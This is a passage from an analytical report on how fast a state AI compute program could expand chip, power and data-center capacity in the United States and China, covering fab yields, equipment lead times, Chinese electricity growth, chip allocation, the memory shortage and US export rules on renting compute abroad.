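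Trained staff are harder to move than machines. TSMC sent many of its new American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more before the Arizona fab opened. Once the machines are running, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer takes about three months to process, so engineers can see the full result of a change only about four times a year. They also run shorter tests on single steps, but some faults appear only in finished chips. By late 2024 the Arizona fab's yields were about as good as those in Taiwan, helped by a process that TSMC had already used in Taiwan for years. A company that tried a new process in a new factory would take longer to reach good yields.

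New packaging lines are the fastest way to add chip production capacity. A program that already had a building could probably get a new line running in 12 to 18 months, including equipment delivery, installation and testing.

### What AI and robots have shortened so far

AI has sped up some of the engineering. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, tested software from the company Pearl Street that automates grid connection studies. The software reproduced in 10 days a study that had taken MISO nearly two years, with broadly matching results. Much of the original time went to collecting data, negotiating and redoing work after projects withdrew, so the whole process will speed up less than the calculation did.

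TSMC has used Nvidia's cuLitho software to calculate the patterns on its chipmaking masks. Nvidia found that the work ran 40 to 60 times as fast on its GPUs as on ordinary processors. The speedup shortens the preparation of a new chip by days or weeks, but doesn't change how long a wafer takes to pass through the fab. Fabs are also already highly automated, with robots carrying wafers between machines, so new robots would have fewer workers to replace.

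Construction robots have made less difference. When the power company AES presented a robot called Maximo in July 2024, the robot had installed about 10 megawatts of solar panels. The EIA expects the United States to add about 36 gigawatts of solar capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, so a hundred times what Maximo had installed would be under 3% of one year's additions. No robot seems to have substantially shortened the construction of a gas plant, a transformer factory or a fab.

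Suppose a power plant needs 12 months of studies, 12 months of permits and 36 months of construction. If AI cut the studies and permits to one month each, and officials approved the permits that quickly, the project would take 38 months instead of 60. Any further gain would have to come from construction. Robots good enough to double the speed of construction would bring the total to 20 months, but someone would first have to build them in large numbers, so they are unlikely to help in the first two years of a program that starts in 2026.

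### What a priority rating can shorten

The estimates below separate time spent waiting in queues from time spent on the remaining work. Where no direct measurement exists, they rely on lead times from before the shortage or on the fastest known project, so several could be wrong by half. The best case assumes enough money, quick permits and a rating that officials use sparingly.

| Item | Usual time in 2026 | Queueing that a rating could remove | Best case |
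|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | Over 4 years | 3 years or more | A few months, by diverting a nearly finished one |
| Large gas plant, once it has a turbine | 3 years or more | Little | 3 years |
| Large power transformer | 2.5 to 4 years | 1.5 to 3 years | 6 to 12 months |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 1 to 3 years | Most of it | 3 to 6 months |
| Small turbines at the site | 1 to 2 years | Most of it | 3 to 6 months |
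| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | None | 2 to 3 years |
| Data center | 2 years | Little | 4 months in an existing building, about a year in a new one |
| Advanced packaging line | 1.5 to 2 years | A few months, for American tools | 1 year |
| Memory fab on an existing campus | 2 to 3 years | None abroad | 2 years |
| Advanced logic fab in the United States | 3.5 to 5 years | Several months, for American tools | 2.5 to 3 years |

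Many of these steps can overlap, so the slowest one determines the completion date. A program approved in December 2026 could have its first sites running on small turbines in existing buildings by the summer of 2027. Sites that needed new transformers and substations could follow in 2028. The first large gas plants would open around the end of 2029, about when the first new American logic fabs could start production.

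For most of a three-year program, extra electricity would come from small turbines, batteries and spare capacity on the existing grid, and the chips would come from factories already running or under construction. The program would still have to order its large power plants and fabs in the first months, as the government did with its aluminum and aircraft factories before wartime production peaked. If officials waited until the second year to see whether they needed the new plants and fabs, these would open after 2030, and by then a president from another party might have canceled the program.

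## China: more state control, more electricity, fewer advanced chips

China's leaders could avoid most of the negotiations with governors, grid operators and judges that could occupy an American president for much of a crash program's first year. The central government sets targets for the provinces, owns the main grid companies, and influences which customers the country's largest chipmaker serves. China also has far more electricity than the United States. But its AI developers are short of compute because the country cannot make enough advanced chips or the memory they need.

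### Twice the electricity, and faster growth

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025*, 2026). Its generating capacity was 3,890 gigawatts, 16.1% more than a year before, according to official data (pv magazine India, *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026). Annual generation rose by almost 500 billion kilowatt-hours, about as much as Germany produces (IntelliNews, *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year*, 2026).

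| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2025, billion kWh | 10,400 (used) | 4,429 (generated) |
| Yearly increase, billion kWh | Almost 500 (2025) | 110 (EIA forecast for 2026) |
| Capacity at the end of 2025, GW | 3,890 | 1,281 |
| Average output or use as a share of capacity | 31% | 40% |
| New solar capacity per year, GW | 315 (2025) | 36 (EIA forecast, average of 2026 and 2027) |

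China therefore added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in one year, equal to 42% of total US capacity. Solar and wind made up 80% of the addition, but thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, also grew by 6% to just over 1,500 gigawatts, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). That growth is about 85 gigawatts of plants that can run at night, more than four times the 18.5 gigawatts in the corrected version of Berg and Ho's estimate.

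Official figures differ on how fast generation grew. Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026) gives the statistics bureau's total of 9,716 billion kilowatt-hours, up only 2.2%, or about 210 billion. The bureau's figures usually leave out small producers, including many owners of rooftop solar panels, which probably explains much of the gap. Even this smaller increase is almost twice the one the EIA expects in the United States in 2026.

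Little of the new supply was spare, because consumption also rose by 5%. Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026) reports a power industry forecast that supply will be tight in some regions in summer. But a program using 18.5 gigawatts around the clock would add only 1.6% to national consumption, about four months of growth at the 2025 pace. China's problem is where and when power is available, and it is much milder than the American power problem. Beijing solved most of its power problem by building power plants for the whole economy over many years, and its plan for data centers contributed much less.

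### Data centers in the west

In 2022 Beijing began a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. About 80% of China's compute was then in the east, and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. The plan was to send work that did not need an instant response to western data centers with cheap power and cool weather. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes eight regional hubs and ten clusters of large data centers, and compares the plan with earlier national projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

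Electricity is much cheaper in western China, but this matters less than the planners assumed. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026) reports solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. A 400-megawatt site paying the lower price instead of the higher one would save about $125 million a year. Its hardware would cost $14 billion at $35 billion per gigawatt, so the annual saving is less than 1% of the hardware cost. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of such a site's total cost over three years. The planners justified the program by noting that electricity can be 70% of a data center's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the chips and the building.

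Provinces competed to build anyway. Shaanxi was not chosen as a hub but built 22 large data centers, hoping to become one. Local governments also gave AI developers vouchers for computing. Eastern cities such as Beijing and Shanghai offered better vouchers than most of the west, which drew customers back east. President Xi Jinping later asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

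Some data centers in western China use only 20 to 30% of their capacity, while the national goal is over 60%. ChinaTalk cites a state newspaper's description of one center outside a western city. Servers filled less than half of its racks and were busy less than 30% of the time, so the center used under 15% of its planned capacity. It cost over 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) a year to run. By late 2024, China had nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation and nearly 400 more under construction or in planning.

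The west lacked customers, fast fiber links and trained staff. In 2021, 87.5% of China's data center workers were in the north, east and south. According to official data from 2025, Hebei, next to Beijing, has the most compute, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, in the west, are fourth and fifth.

Defenders of the plan think critics judge it by the wrong measure. A reader who wrote to ChinaTalk argued that "west" in Chinese policy often means any less developed region, and that the plan's real aim is to match each kind of computing to a suitable place. The newsletter writer kdwalmsley goes further in *"Experts" wrong again*, arguing that the surplus is paying off because foreign technology companies now rent it, while other countries cannot build data centers fast enough.

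Foreign tenants would show that some of the buildings are useful, but not that the subsidies were worth it. The skeptics' evidence is also limited, because much of it describes 2024 and early 2025, and demand has risen since then. In September 2026 The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* reported that Chinese AI companies were straining to find enough compute for their chatbots and agents. No recent national figure for data center use seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how much of the surplus remains.

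A crash program would also have fewer problems using data centers in western China than commercial operators do, because training runs and experiments do not need quick responses to users. It could therefore put its own accelerators in half-empty buildings there. But some western hubs mainly house ordinary servers, and their buildings may lack the cooling and wiring that AI racks need.

Beijing has since tightened control. It bars cities whose data centers run at under 50% of capacity from building new large ones. Officials also plan to link underused centers into one network that sells spare compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Linking them is difficult because they use different hardware and software. The same problem would make it hard to pool American chips from many owners.

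### Deciding who gets the chips

China's government intervenes more directly in the supply of chips than in electricity. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, runs China's most advanced production lines. Central and local officials help decide how much of that capacity each chip designer gets, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. This is allocation like that of the Controlled Materials Plan, except that China divides capacity among a handful of companies it knows well, while the plan covered thousands of contractors.

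Officials also tell buyers which chips to buy. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* reports an order that state-backed data centers use only Chinese AI chips. In November 2025 China began subsidizing up to half of the electricity bill for data centers that use domestic chips, which need more power for the same work. Based on ChinaTalk's cost estimates, the subsidy would cut a data center's total costs by only about 2.5% over three years, or perhaps twice that with less efficient chips. Direct orders probably had more effect than the subsidy.

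Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 66% in 2024 to 55% in 2025 as buyers changed suppliers. By June 2026, Deng expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of AI servers (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). American export controls also pushed buyers toward Chinese suppliers, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from Beijing's orders.

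The allocation did not end the shortage. According to a November 2025 report on Magzter, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had delayed a model for lack of chips, and authorities were steering SMIC's output toward Huawei. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that Huawei's main AI accelerator had sold out by August 2026 and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In November, DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the newest Chinese chips, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*.

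### How many chips SMIC can make

Beijing has paid to expand chip production since at least 2014, when it created a national investment fund. CSIS puts government support for chip self-sufficiency at more than $100 billion. Local governments add their own money. The city of Dongguan, for example, backs a chipmaker founded in late 2023 that plans to make advanced chips with Huawei's support. Hua Hong, which used to make only older kinds of chip, has begun developing advanced ones after officials demanded more domestic production.

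The United States and its allies do not let China buy ASML's most advanced machines. SMIC therefore prints fine circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and makes defects more likely. Its best process, N+3, is supposed to perform like a 5-nanometer one.

SMIC does not describe any of its factories as advanced, so outsiders have to estimate their output. Nikkei Asia's sources put China's output of advanced wafers at under 20,000, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. The SemiAnalysis figures may be higher partly because they measure capacity rather than actual output.

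The yield is just as uncertain. The table assumes 60 large dies per wafer and shows how many would work each month.

| Wafers per month | 30% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei Asia) | 360,000 | 720,000 |
| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 810,000 | 1,620,000 |

The highest result is 4.5 times the lowest. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so even the lowest result would be enough for about 2 million accelerators a year if Huawei got every wafer and used none for phones. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), a report from a small news site, estimates that a 910C does 60 to 70% as much work as an H100 when running language models. On those figures, SMIC could support about 1.4 million H100 equivalents a year, far fewer than the United States receives but more than Huawei seems to be making.

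### The memory shortage

Huawei probably makes fewer accelerators than SMIC's wafers would allow because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. The world is on course to add about 29 million H100 equivalents this year. If Nvidia supplies 60% of them, Huawei would add fewer than 700,000, about as many as Anthropic and Amazon have at New Carlisle. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

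According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in late November 2026. Huawei sells accelerators with memory under its own name but does not reveal who makes it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, planned to start producing a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory by the end of the year. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory chips worked, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. CXMT would therefore need roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working chips.

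A government can buy more wafers and might accept losses that would stop a private company, but neither would quickly raise the yield. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as production grows through 2030, when weaker manufacturing processes would become the main limit. A Chinese state program could therefore face the same shortages in the same order as an American one, but several years later and with far fewer chips.

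### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, many of them in Southeast Asia. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that these rented chips supply about 30% of the companies' AI compute. The IFP had projected that the rented compute would amount to about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

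An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to cut this off. It requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 16,000 units, and 750 H100s reach the threshold.

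That is tiny compared with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3. The rule adds up the compute in data centers that are linked to work as one, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting customers among several sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centers that serve Chinese companies must identify who is using their chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

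Companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China," and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data center plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The AI developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI has already missed its November date for a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. Z.AI instead released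 a model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it perform like models about three or four times its size.

These forecasts date from the first days of the rule, and Washington may grant licenses or enforce it weakly. But rented compute abroad was already a poor basis for a Chinese state program before the rule, because Beijing cannot give orders to a data center in Malaysia and Washington controls the data center's chip supply.

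### What Beijing could pool

If foreign data centers supply Chinese companies with 1 million H100 equivalents, and that is 30% of what those companies use, they use about 3.3 million in total, of which 2.3 million are in China. This combines two separate estimates and could be far off. A government that took over all 2.3 million would have only about 8% of the computing power likely to be running in the United States at the end of 2026, but about a third more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even if each H100 equivalent used as much power as an H100, the 2.3 million would need about 3.2 gigawatts, less than 0.3% of China's average electricity use.

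Smuggling could change the total considerably. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 2.2 million H100 equivalents at the world average of about 670 watts each, though it is unclear how many of them the 30% estimate already includes. The paper's public evidence is trade statistics. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China, because many servers pass through other countries. The statistics also include ordinary servers, and the $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 would buy only about 0.3 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware. The rest of the estimate depends on private data.

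*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that a Chinese ministry aims for 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the target is equivalent to about 10 million H100s, roughly a third of what the United States is likely to have in 2026. The planned investment averages $106 billion a year, about a seventh of what the four largest American buyers plan to spend this year.

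Beijing gave up compute that it could have used at once so that Huawei and SMIC would have more customers. According to Kok and colleagues, it withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, equal to about a quarter of the compute inside the country. American officials had opened the way for such sales in January, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), though Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s. Withholding approval may help China if its memory production catches up around 2030, but a crash program that needed results in 2027 or 2028 would have been better off with the chips.
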